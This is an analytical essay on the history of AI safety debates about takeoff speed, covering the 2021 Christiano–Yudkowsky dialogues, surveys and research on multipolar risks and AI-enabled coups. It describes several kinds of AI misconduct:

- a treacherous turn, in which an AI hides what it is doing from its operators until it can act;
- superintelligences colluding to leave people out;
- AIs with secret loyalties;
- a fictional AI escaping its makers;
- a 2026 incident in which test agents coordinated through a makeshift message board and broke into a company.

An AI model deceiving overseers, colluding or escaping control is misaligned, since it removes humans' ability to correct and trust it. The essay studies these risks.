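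Adamczewski complained that people had explained the newer arguments in less detail than the old ones, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated whom. He asked researchers to state which arguments motivated them.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, responded that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, whereas the gradual loss of human values depends on the gap between AIs and people. A thousand evenly matched AIs could therefore be as dangerous as one if they all had the wrong goals. Shah himself was motivated by a more general belief that AI would have a very large impact and that it was worth trying to make that impact good.

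Sammy Martin replied in 2020 that the shift was smaller than it seemed, because people had confused "fast" with "discontinuous". Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued that progress would be extremely fast once AI reached human level. Christiano agreed, but disagreed with them about whether it would already be fast before then. So Martin thought researchers had become less confident of a jump but hadn't abandoned the basic argument that human-level AI could quickly become much more powerful.

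Martin seems right that both sides shared this premise, but they drew different conclusions from it about whether there would be a lone winner. A self-improving AI might take over a world with no other advanced AI, but Christiano didn't expect it to arrive in such a world. Martin thought continuity mattered for research. If progress is continuous, people can use slightly weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones, even when progress is fast. A large jump would leave too wide a gap for this, and researchers might have to specify good goals correctly on the first attempt.

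In 2023, Tom Davidson published a detailed model of a takeoff that is continuous and fast. It estimates how much more computing power and how much better software AI needs to go from doing a fifth of human work to doing all of it, and how quickly investment and research will supply them. In the model, AI does more of the research as it improves, so progress accelerates without a jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that he expected the change to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. He gave about a 25% chance that the change would take less than one year and about a 10% chance that it would take less than three months, although he said these numbers were far from settled. The model covers AI in the world as a whole, so it doesn't predict whether one project would pull ahead.

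### How many researchers changed their minds?

Most of the evidence that gradualism spread is people's impressions. In 2018 Christiano wrote that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him. In early 2020 the philosopher William MacAskill said in a podcast interview that many of the most prominent people no longer made Bostrom's arguments, but he added that he had "no conception of how common adherence to different arguments" was.

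Yudkowsky, who disagreed with Christiano, had a similar impression. In 2021 he complained that people kept "nodding along" to essays like Christiano's. Some readers reported that *Takeoff speeds* had made them expect a more continuous takeoff. At least one came to expect a less continuous takeoff, because Christiano's arguments were weaker than they had expected.

MIRI's researchers published no full reply for several years, which might have looked like agreement. In *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and his colleagues still disagreed with Christiano but had been busy with other work.

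The best measurement from these years comes from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at leading safety and governance organizations, including MIRI, FHI and AI Impacts, as well as some independent researchers, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide their probability among five scenarios and "other". The five were the takeover by a single AI described in *Superintelligence*, two more gradual failures that Christiano had described in 2019, war, and misuse.

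As a group, the researchers surveyed rated all the scenarios about equally likely, according to a summary in the comments on the survey, although individuals often strongly favoured some over others. By 2020, then, the group as a whole did not treat takeover by a single AI as the default scenario.

The survey doesn't measure how likely the researchers thought a fast takeoff was, because they answered on the assumption that a catastrophe had happened. Suppose a researcher gives fast takeoff a 20% chance, and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 40% if takeoff is fast and 5% if it is slow. The chance of a fast takeoff ending in catastrophe is then 8%, and the chance of a slow takeoff ending in catastrophe is 4%. Given a catastrophe, this researcher would think takeoff was twice as likely to have been fast as slow, despite thinking a fast takeoff unlikely overall.

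For the same reason, people could doubt that a jump would happen and still base their work on the possibility. One of Adamczewski's readers had the impression that many people motivated by the older arguments thought a jump less than 50% likely, but likely enough to prepare for. Such a person might come to expect more gradual progress without changing what they worked on.

A single survey also can't show change over time, and later surveys haven't supplied the missing evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still notes a lack of data on which safety arguments and scenarios AI experts find most plausible.

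The change may have come as much from new people joining the field as from people changing their minds. Another of Adamczewski's readers pointed out that some people in 2010 surely thought misuse was the main risk from AI, but that the AI safety community didn't yet include them. As the community grew, its average opinion could have moved even if nobody in it had changed their mind. This matters because the takeoff explanation predicts that people who changed their minds also changed what they worked on. To test that, someone would have had to survey the same researchers in, say, 2015 and 2021, and nobody seems to have done so.

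## What did the 2021 MIRI dialogues show about gradual progress and worlds with many AIs?

By autumn 2021, MIRI had gone three and a half years without fully replying to Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky replied in full on 14 September, typing his objections into a chatroom as he worked through the essay, and then argued with Christiano until after midnight. Their exchange was part of a series of conversations that autumn. MIRI published them with very little editing, the last in early 2022. Ngo, Shah and Soares also took part, as did Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Carl Shulman, who had earlier worked at MIRI.

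In the 2021 MIRI dialogues, Christiano and Yudkowsky talked almost entirely about how AI would improve, and hardly at all about what many AIs would do. If expecting gradual progress leads people to think about worlds with many AIs, Christiano should have raised such worlds and Yudkowsky should have dismissed them.

### Would the economy give warning?

In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected world output to grow about 5% a year until the day an AI killed everyone. He didn't expect the four-year doubling of output that defines Christiano's slow takeoff.

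Yudkowsky expected AI to become capable of overriding governments before it had much effect on the economy, mainly because governments regulate so much of it. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is for permission to sell it. If approval takes a year, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour shortens the whole process by about 0.25%. Yudkowsky thought most of the economy worked like this. Self-driving cars that handle 99% of situations, he argued, are nearly worthless on existing roads. They would be valuable in a new city with no other traffic, if anyone could get permission to build one. He allowed that in a world with open borders and few limits on building, output might well double before AI could override governments.

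Christiano replied that he expected fast growth to start in factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors and data centres, not in housing or medicine. He thought it unlikely that every country would block all five. In a further discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky a week later, Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its own chips, which didn't need approval from regulators or customers. Christiano guessed that the industries making AI and its hardware would account for 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement.

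This partly persuaded Yudkowsky. If chip-making were 2.5% of the world economy and quadrupled because AI ran the whole production cycle, world output would rise by less than a tenth, but he agreed that such growth would look like part of a takeoff. World output was also a poor subject for a bet, because Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings before the world ended.

### Does a slightly worse AI have a slightly smaller effect?

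Yudkowsky objected more generally to inferring gradual impact from gradual technological progress. He accepted Christiano's premise that a slightly worse AI usually comes before a better one, but denied that 95% of the technology brings even 10% of the impact. He asked which company before Amazon had most of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

His most interesting example is an AI that wants to hide what it is doing. If it can conceal only 95% of the meaning of its actions, it has good reason to behave, because its operators would notice the rest. Once it is sure it can conceal everything, it can act. Its ability has improved only slightly, perhaps within hours, but its behaviour has changed completely. This is the treacherous turn again, used here to argue that smooth progress in ability can produce a sudden event.

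Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's reply about chimpanzees. He argued that evolution selected our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build power stations, even though evolution may not have been selecting for that ability. He took this to show that some small additions to a mind make it far more general, no matter who or what designs it.

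To find out exactly where Christiano and Yudkowsky differed, Cotra asked how long an AI would take to improve itself to superintelligence. Christiano ruled out two hours, because an AI that could do it in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but doubted that the slower AI would come more than two years earlier, which it would have to do to reach superintelligence first.

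Christiano guessed that the time required would halve each year. Falling from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, and so about thirteen years, which means an AI that needed two years would have finished long before any AI could do it in two hours. Yudkowsky instead expected a threshold. An AI below it would never reach superintelligence by itself, however long it ran, while an AI not far above it would get there quickly.

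Even in Christiano's view, gradual progress could end abruptly. In the fastest takeoff he found plausible, though unlikely, AI output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, then doubles in six months, then in three, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, all the remaining doublings would fit into a single year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed much more about the years before AI takes over the research than about what would follow.

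### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Yudkowsky repeatedly said that events such as AlphaGo's victories had surprised people who reasoned like Christiano and Hanson. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overrating the jump, and tried to measure it. Before DeepMind's work, Go programs had improved by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. That gain took five years, but would have taken about sixteen at the earlier rate.

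He made deductions for the extra computing power the program used during games and for the rating inflation that comes from a program playing itself. He had first estimated that it was five years ahead of the nearest competition. After the correction, he settled on roughly ten years ahead of the trend and admitted that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". Ten years is just enough to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure.

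The admission weakened his case less than it might seem, because he had an explanation for the jump in Go. Hardly anyone had spent money on Go before DeepMind, and progress jumps when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers. He expected investors to put trillions of dollars into AI before it became powerful enough to transform the world, so no newcomer could outspend the field as DeepMind had.

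Yudkowsky answered that people can always find a smooth line once they know where it has to end, and asked whether Christiano had predicted AlphaGo's success beforehand. The question was fair, but Yudkowsky had no prediction of his own. He hadn't disagreed with the professional forecasters who gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo is decent evidence that jumps happen in neglected areas, but it is little evidence of either man's foresight.

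### The mainstream or an odd corner

The disagreement that matters most for a *local* takeoff is about where powerful AI will come from. Yudkowsky drew on the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovators rely on "secrets", discoverable truths that few people believe. In Yudkowsky's reading, *Takeoff speeds* assumes that AI will have no secrets by the end. Everyone would already know the crucial approach, so nobody could spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He thought the history of technology looked different. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, was a small project that had little to do with most of the world's spending on transport.

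In the autumn of 2021, while the dialogues were still running, researchers released EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed it as a test case in November, and Yudkowsky suggested that the reported results, if true, falsified Christiano's view. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the best comparable program would have needed four times as much practice. Christiano guessed that results on the same benchmark had improved fourfold two years earlier and twofold in between, so another fourfold gain in a field where few people were trying didn't trouble him.

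He said he would be troubled by a big practical application that came from a clever insight in a field without much competition. He agreed that his view depends on transformative AI coming from a mainstream line of work, one with more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021. If it came from a neglected field, the project that found it would have no close rivals, and gradual progress elsewhere would offer no protection.

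So far the evidence favours Christiano. The leading systems of 2026 descend from language models, the most crowded part of the field. Yudkowsky had said that a single project costing over $50 billion would start to look like Christiano's world, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data-centre programme, although that covers many sites and models. Even in 2021 Yudkowsky agreed, when Ngo pressed him, that GPT-3 was at least some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. None of this refutes Yudkowsky, who can still say, as Byrnes does, that the decisive kind of AI hasn't appeared yet.

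Christiano did worse on the smaller question of how long leads last. He thought Nvidia was selling its AI chips for ten times their cost, and he predicted that competitors such as Google would erode this advantage. Nvidia was still the dominant supplier in 2026. One company can evidently stay ahead for years in a well-funded, competitive industry, though a lead in chips is far short of outgrowing the rest of the world.

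### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, industry revenues and wages. Yudkowsky kept declining because he also expected current trends to mostly continue over the next few years, and his distinctive predictions were about the very end. In the comments below their first transcript, they finally found a forecast they disagreed on. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

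Christiano began at about 1% for an AI gold medal by 2024 and under 4% by the end of 2025. He raised his figure after looking at past problems and at the scores that had earned gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which he posted in early 2022, he set out the final version:

- **Gold medal.** Christiano gave 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, to an AI winning gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Developers had to have built the AI before the contest it entered, and, as a prediction market titled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes the terms, it had to keep to the time limits of an existing challenge for AI systems. Christiano dropped that challenge's demand that the developers release their code.
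- **Hardest problem.** Christiano gave 4% to an AI solving the single hardest problem in one of those years. He would normally count problem 6 as the hardest, but would count problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 algebra. Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, but took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit, scoring 35 points, exactly enough for gold. The original challenge had asked for proofs that a computer could check, and these models wrote theirs in ordinary language, but they clearly achieved the result that the two men had in mind.

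Neither model solved problem 6, which was that year's hardest by Christiano's rule. In 2024, DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which very few contestants managed. But under the rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and the system failed problem 3. Christiano's less likely event therefore seems not to have happened.

Yudkowsky won by a modest margin. He had given an AI winning gold about twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who began undecided about which of them was the better forecaster should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. If no AI had won gold, they would have moved only from 50% to about 52% in favour of Christiano, because both had thought a gold medal unlikely.

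The result's implications for takeoff are less clear. Christiano had said that an AI gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to about 50%, a large change for one event. But he had also said that few people had worked on theorem-proving, so the field had plenty of easy gains left, and his view allows for surprises in neglected fields. Two companies also reached the same score at the same contest and announced it within days of each other, so even if the medal is evidence of a faster takeoff, it does not suggest that one project was leaving the others behind.

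### How much of the series was about many AIs?

Very little of the 2021 MIRI dialogues concerns worlds with many AIs. In the long exchange about *Takeoff speeds* and the follow-up with Cotra, Yudkowsky and Christiano say almost nothing about AIs that check or bargain with one another. The summaries in MIRI's index of the series mention relations between states twice. Yudkowsky predicts that governments will fail to prepare for AI or coordinate over it, and he, Ngo and Shulman discuss how the United States and China might cooperate.

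The other topics are mostly about one system. Soares compared a capable plan to a laser beam that must keep refocusing to hit a distant target, to explain why such a plan would also tend to correct for people's attempts to redirect it. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* started from problems such as chess, which AI had solved with much less generality than people once expected, and then considered what kind of training would keep an AI to bounded tasks. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) discussed why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its alignment does.

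The participants in the 2021 MIRI dialogues often discussed competition between projects, but mostly as evidence about how fast AI would advance. They asked whether investors would notice a profitable approach, whether rivals would copy it and how much they would spend. They didn't ask what those rivals might do to each other, or to everyone else, once they had the AIs. Christiano expected smooth growth because he expected many evenly matched projects, but he didn't discuss what else might follow from having so many.

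They came closest when discussing a remark about military power in *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano had written that if one project's AI could give it a decisive strategic advantage, somebody else could have spent less on a weaker AI a little earlier, gained a large military lead and used it to take the first project's property. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes every project can control the most powerful AI it can build. If alignment is hard, a project may have an AI that could win a war but not dare to use it at full power.

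For him, by contrast, rivalry between projects was a reason to align one very powerful system, much as it had been in 2008. A careful project might have an AI that it could use to protect the world, but need more than six months to make it safe. If others have the same technology, one of them will run it without waiting. With twenty projects, each with a 10% chance of releasing an uncontrollable AI, the chance that at least one does so is about 88% (1 − 0.9^20), if the chances are independent. So he wanted a single aligned AI to carry out what he called a pivotal act, which would stop every later AI from destroying the world.

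Yudkowsky also didn't think a gradual takeoff would give governments time to step in. Christiano expected the world to be in turmoil, and probably frightened, before the most powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid-19, which unfolded over many months in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories.

Whether gradual progress makes a world of many AIs worth analysing seems to depend on how long that world would last before something far more powerful replaced it. Yudkowsky could imagine a strange period of "half-genius" systems lasting three months or two years. If it lasts three months, any treaties and laws written in that time won't matter much. Christiano expected several years with many comparable AIs, and what happens between their owners in those years could decide who builds the next ones and how carefully. The analysis looks well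 worth doing on his forecast, so it is striking that nobody in these exchanges took it up at length.

When Yudkowsky asked Christiano why he feared AI more than bioengineering, Christiano answered that it is easy to change the future by creating new competitors with different goals, and much harder to do so by releasing a germ. He called the threat from misalignment "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", although he thought a fast takeoff made early preparation more valuable. He had rejected the forecast of a sudden lone winner but still saw the goals of AI systems as the main danger.

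In his follow-up comments, Yudkowsky granted for the sake of argument that progress might come from many small innovations, with dozens of projects competing and no secrets left to find, but he thought everyone would still die.

Yudkowsky explained why several superintelligences wouldn't help in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published in June 2022, a few months after the dialogues ended. If twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with people, he expected them to make a deal that left people out, because they could reason about each other's code well enough to know which promises would hold and people could not. Christiano replied the same month that schemes for using AIs to check each other needn't depend on what the AIs want. Developers can train an AI to find faults in another AI's work, and the training will favour an AI that reports faults over one that keeps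 quiet to protect the other. That seems a good answer for AIs in training, but it is weaker for finished systems that belong to different owners and that nobody is training any more.

### MIRI's case in 2025

In 2025, MIRI restated its position in an essay, *The Problem*, and Yudkowsky and Soares did so in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay argues that AI will not stop at human level, that superhuman AI will very probably pursue goals, that with current methods these will be the wrong goals, and that an AI with the wrong goals would be lethal. None of these claims specifies how long AI will take to go from human level to superintelligence, and none requires one project to outgrow the others. All four could be true even if a superintelligence arrived after twenty years of steady progress, with ten others close behind.

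The book's thesis doesn't depend on takeoff speed either, since it applies to any group that builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques. Yudkowsky and Soares do illustrate it with the older picture of a single AI, called Sable, which escapes its makers' control. A fast takeoff would also make matters worse by leaving less time to react. But readers who expect takeoff to be slow and widely shared can't dismiss the argument on that ground. They would have to deny that wrong goals are likely, or show that people and other AIs could contain a system that had them.

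MIRI's proposed remedy has changed more than its diagnosis. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 for a small project that could act without the world's agreement. The 2025 texts propose that governments agree to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide, the kind of plan he had called vulnerable to a single defector. MIRI had already shifted its priorities from technical research to policy and public communication in early 2024. Its leaders made that change because they had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, not because they now expected gradual, distributed growth.

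This fits poorly with the takeoff explanation, which predicts that people turn to institutions when they stop expecting one AI to win. The forecast may still have mattered. Yudkowsky granted a world of many projects only for the sake of argument, and if he first focused on the design of each AI because he expected foom, that focus could easily have outlasted its original reason. But by 2021 his focus no longer depended on the forecast, if it ever had, because he also believed that alignment is very hard and that one failure in a sufficiently capable AI is enough to kill everyone. He had held the second belief since at least 2001, when he warned designers not to count on a friendly majority among millions of AIs.

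## Did work on structural risks follow the change in takeoff views?

The takeoff explanation predicts that work on rivalry and incentives grew as belief in a fast, local takeoff weakened, especially among people who had changed their minds. Christiano's essay of February 2018 is a convenient dividing line. Of seven prominent works on these subjects from 2013 to 2021, six came out after it, which seems to support the explanation. The other is a 2013 model of competition, motivated by the idea that the winner might take everything.

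### A race that only one team can win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), written at FHI, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be powerful enough to transform the world. A team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions, so even one that would rather be careful may skip some for fear that a rival will finish first.

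In the model, each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. A team scores 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

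Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by about δ/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases its AI is now δ more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*ne*). If μ/(*ne*) is above 1, the teams take full precautions.

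With μ = 1 and complete enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. If each of the two bitter rivals learns its own capability, the average risk rises from 50% to about 67%. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader is less careful when the race is close, because its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

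This danger is structural, but it depends on how much a team would lose by coming second. If many projects were going to share the benefits of AI, *e* would probably be low and nobody would have much reason to hurry. So belief in a winner-take-all takeoff led to work on competition, which the simplest form of the takeoff explanation doesn't predict.

A defender of the explanation could reply that the race happens before anyone has powerful AI. A fast, local takeoff would make that race more important, though it would make relations among AIs afterwards unimportant. In the model, fewer teams and a longer lead both reduce the risk, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's hope for one careful project. On this narrower reading, gradualism should have increased work on worlds with many powerful AIs, and the race model doesn't count against the explanation.

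### Six works after 2018

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out a research agenda for FHI on the politics of AI. He listed great-power war, lasting totalitarianism and the erosion of values through competition alongside the danger of misaligned AI. He treated the speed of AI progress as a question for researchers.

Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) for *Lawfare*, a website on national security law. They complained that people sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse, and so looked only at the last step before the harm. Suppose AI helps one country find another's missile launchers and submarines. The second country may fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so have a reason to fire first in a crisis. The AI has worked as its makers intended, and nobody has used it for anything that armed forces don't already do. This argument doesn't depend on any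 assumption about takeoff, because ordinary progress in sensors and image analysis would be enough to create the risk.

Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Clifton asked how powerful AIs might fail to reach agreements or might carry out threats against each other. He discussed takeoff and noted that conflict would be less likely once a single actor dominated.

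Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), examined how groups of people might delegate tasks to groups of AIs. Later that year Dafoe and seven co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, about building AIs that can find and keep to mutually beneficial arrangements. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch described scenarios in which automated companies trade with one another until the economy no longer serves people.

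| Date | Authors | Subject | Is takeoff a reason for the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Teams racing to build the first AI | Yes: they assume the first AI will transform the world |
| August 2018 | Dafoe | The politics of AI, including war and racing | No: speed is an open question |
| February 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Conditions that make harm more likely | No |
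| December 2019 | Clifton | Conflict between powerful AIs | Partly: the problem is larger if no single actor dominates |
| Mid-2020 | Critch and Krueger | Many people delegating to many AIs | Not the main reason |
| December 2020 | Dafoe and seven co-authors | AIs that cooperate | No |
| March 2021 | Critch | An automated economy that leaves people behind | No: he tells slow and fast versions |

The dates of this work fit the takeoff explanation better than the authors' stated reasons do. Only Clifton connects the value of his work to whether one actor will dominate, and none of the authors says they took up the work because they had stopped believing in foom. Critch tells his story at two speeds, which suggests that he cared much more about how many AIs there would be than about how fast they would improve.

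The list also leaves out earlier work on worlds with many AIs. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) was about competition gradually eliminating what people value. In 2014, Yudkowsky, Christiano and four co-authors published *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which explains how programs that can read each other's code could use Löb's theorem to prove that they will cooperate. The same theorem makes it hard for an AI to trust its successor. MIRI researchers were therefore working on relations between AIs when MIRI was the main proponent of the foom forecast.

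### Dafoe's three perspectives

Dafoe (2020) states the link between takeoff and priorities most clearly. The essay, *AI Governance*, has the same main title as his agenda and describes three ways of looking at advanced AI.

The *superintelligence perspective* is about an AI agent whose abilities vastly exceed those of people, as in the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Dafoe calls it "most illuminating under scenarios involving fast takeoff". In the *ecology perspective*, the world contains many kinds of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. He cites Hanson's emulations and Drexler's services as examples. The third perspective treats AI as a *general purpose technology*, like steam power or electricity, and he thinks this is closest to what most economists and policy analysts believe.

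Dafoe then argues that the more someone expects one machine to gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially through rapid self-improvement that starts soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on AI safety and the most advanced laboratories. That person should find the groups most likely to build superintelligence and help them develop good safety expertise and a good culture. Someone who expects an ecology of AIs, or expects AI to be a general purpose technology, should spread their effort more widely, because existing institutions would then do more to shape the outcome.

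He uses the combustion engine to explain why wider expertise would help. It contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change, but it is hard to blame any of these on one careless or malicious person, or to find one person who could have prevented it. He then gives five ways in which AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without a single superintelligence:

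- Better sensors and cyberweapons could make nuclear war more likely.
- Shifts in power between countries could break down the bargains that keep them at peace.
- Automation and surveillance could produce extreme inequality or totalitarian rule.
- Mass manipulation could leave democracies unable to deliberate competently.
- Competition could push countries and companies to give up anything they value that doesn't help them win.

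Dafoe recommends a broad portfolio and wants the field to have close connections to computer science, social science and policymaking. He doesn't ask readers to choose one of the three perspectives, and competition is important in all of them. In the superintelligence perspective, a winner-take-all race gives each developer an incentive to cut corners, as in the 2013 model. Progress in managing that competition can reduce the burden on safety research.

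The essay supports the takeoff explanation because Dafoe, a leading figure in AI governance, says that beliefs about takeoff should affect what people work on. But this is advice, and he doesn't claim that anyone had followed it. He gives a different reason why people worried about extinction often prefer the superintelligence perspective, which is probably that it offers the most novel, concrete and direct ways for humanity to lose all its power. Such vivid scenarios could keep people focused on single systems even if they thought a gradual takeoff was more likely.

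### What else was changing

Dafoe doesn't seem to have moved from single systems to institutions. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he says his academic work before AI began with technological determinism (the question of how far people control the direction of technology) and then moved to great-power politics. His answer to a saying that technology only opens a door was that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Given that background, he would probably have written about structural risk whatever Christiano had published.

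Most of the other authors were also new to the debate. Zwetsloot was a political scientist, and the DeepMind researchers came from machine learning. Critch is the most likely to have changed his views, since he had worked at MIRI. But in 2016, while still there, he extended the work on programs that prove they will cooperate to cover programs with limited computing power. His interest in many agents began before *Takeoff speeds*, so he isn't good evidence that gradualism changed anyone's research.

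Deep learning made it possible to study conflict between AIs because it produced agents good enough to compete with each other. In 2017, Joel Leibo, Thore Graepel and colleagues at DeepMind trained two AI agents to gather apples in a simple video game. Either agent could fire a beam that removed the other from play for a while, and they learned to do so more often when apples were scarce. Leibo and Graepel, who later co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, started this research a year before Christiano's essay.

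Governments also wanted advice on competition. China announced in July 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States Congress created a commission on AI and national security in 2018. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that Zwetsloot joined, opened in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Any of this could have led to more work on rivalry even if views on takeoff had not changed.

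Funding doesn't always come before the research, though. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which Dafoe helped to found, began with a $15 million commitment in 2021, after the paper on cooperative AI. Gradualism may also have helped indirectly. If the field had still expected one AI to decide everything, newcomers who wrote about institutions might have been less welcome and received less funding. The available evidence doesn't rule this out, but it is a weaker claim than the original prediction that people who changed their minds would change their work.

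### Explosion forecasts return

The expectation of an intelligence explosion returned in 2025 and 2026, which allows another test. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wrote on 3 October 2026 that the idea is old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe an explosion might happen soon (reported in Dong, 2026, *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper*, a Chinese news article). If this expectation leads people to neglect structural risks, work on those risks should have slowed as it returned.

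Some people who expected an intelligence explosion wrote about institutions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that the number of AIs the world could run as researchers was growing about 25-fold a year, ten-fold from efficiency and 2.5-fold from extra hardware. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They thought that once AI matched human researchers, a century of technological progress within a decade was more likely than not. They gave roughly even odds that AI would also set off an accelerating loop of software improvements without more hardware.

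They opposed what they called the "all or nothing" view, that everything depends on alignment because an aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems. They argued that some problems would arrive before such an AI did, and that some solutions would work only if adopted in advance. For example, a country that already knew it had won would have little reason to sign an agreement to share power.

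MacAskill and Moorhouse also thought that speed itself would strain institutions. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They therefore saw the expectation of an explosion as a reason to work on institutions immediately.

The following month, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, considered how a small group of people could use AI to seize a country. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors identified three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

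- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that are loyal only to them.
- Somebody could build secret loyalties into AIs that other people trust.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AIs that are superhuman at strategy, weapons development or hacking.

The summary from Forethought, the research organization where the three work, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt this. In its discussion of exclusive access, the report separates concentration between AI projects, where one project gets far ahead, from concentration within a project, where a few insiders control what it has built. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally, gives an example of the second, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and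 begin to use it for their own ends. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their best systems with several groups, and governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier.

Davidson studied takeoff before he studied coups, and in 2023 he modelled a fast, continuous takeoff. His website lists coups and takeoff speeds as his two recent themes. He and Robert Wiblin connected them in a 2025 interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, where the risk factors include automated AI research and how fast AI improves. Davidson's expectation of rapid progress gave him a reason to study who would control the AI.

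Some of the same worries arise under slower forecasts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is about AI that improves incrementally, warns that governments depend on soldiers and police who can refuse orders, and that AI could remove this check. MacAskill and Moorhouse have nearly the same concern about "loyal automated militaries". Researchers can reach this concern from either forecast, so their work on it is weak evidence of which takeoff they expect.

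The older association between an intelligence explosion and misalignment persists. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who fear extinction from superintelligence also tend to expect automated AI research to speed up progress dramatically. Some authors may also choose neglected topics because others already cover alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they gave AI takeover little space for this reason, although they thought it deserved more attention than it was getting.

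Multi-agent research has probably also grown because groups of AIs have become common. Hammond and colleagues gave the earlier rarity of such groups as one reason the subject had been neglected. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, coordinated through it and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. After that, people could see why interactions between AIs might matter without relying on a theory of takeoff. The reports of 2025 came before this incident, but companies were already building many more agents by then.

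### One explosion or several?

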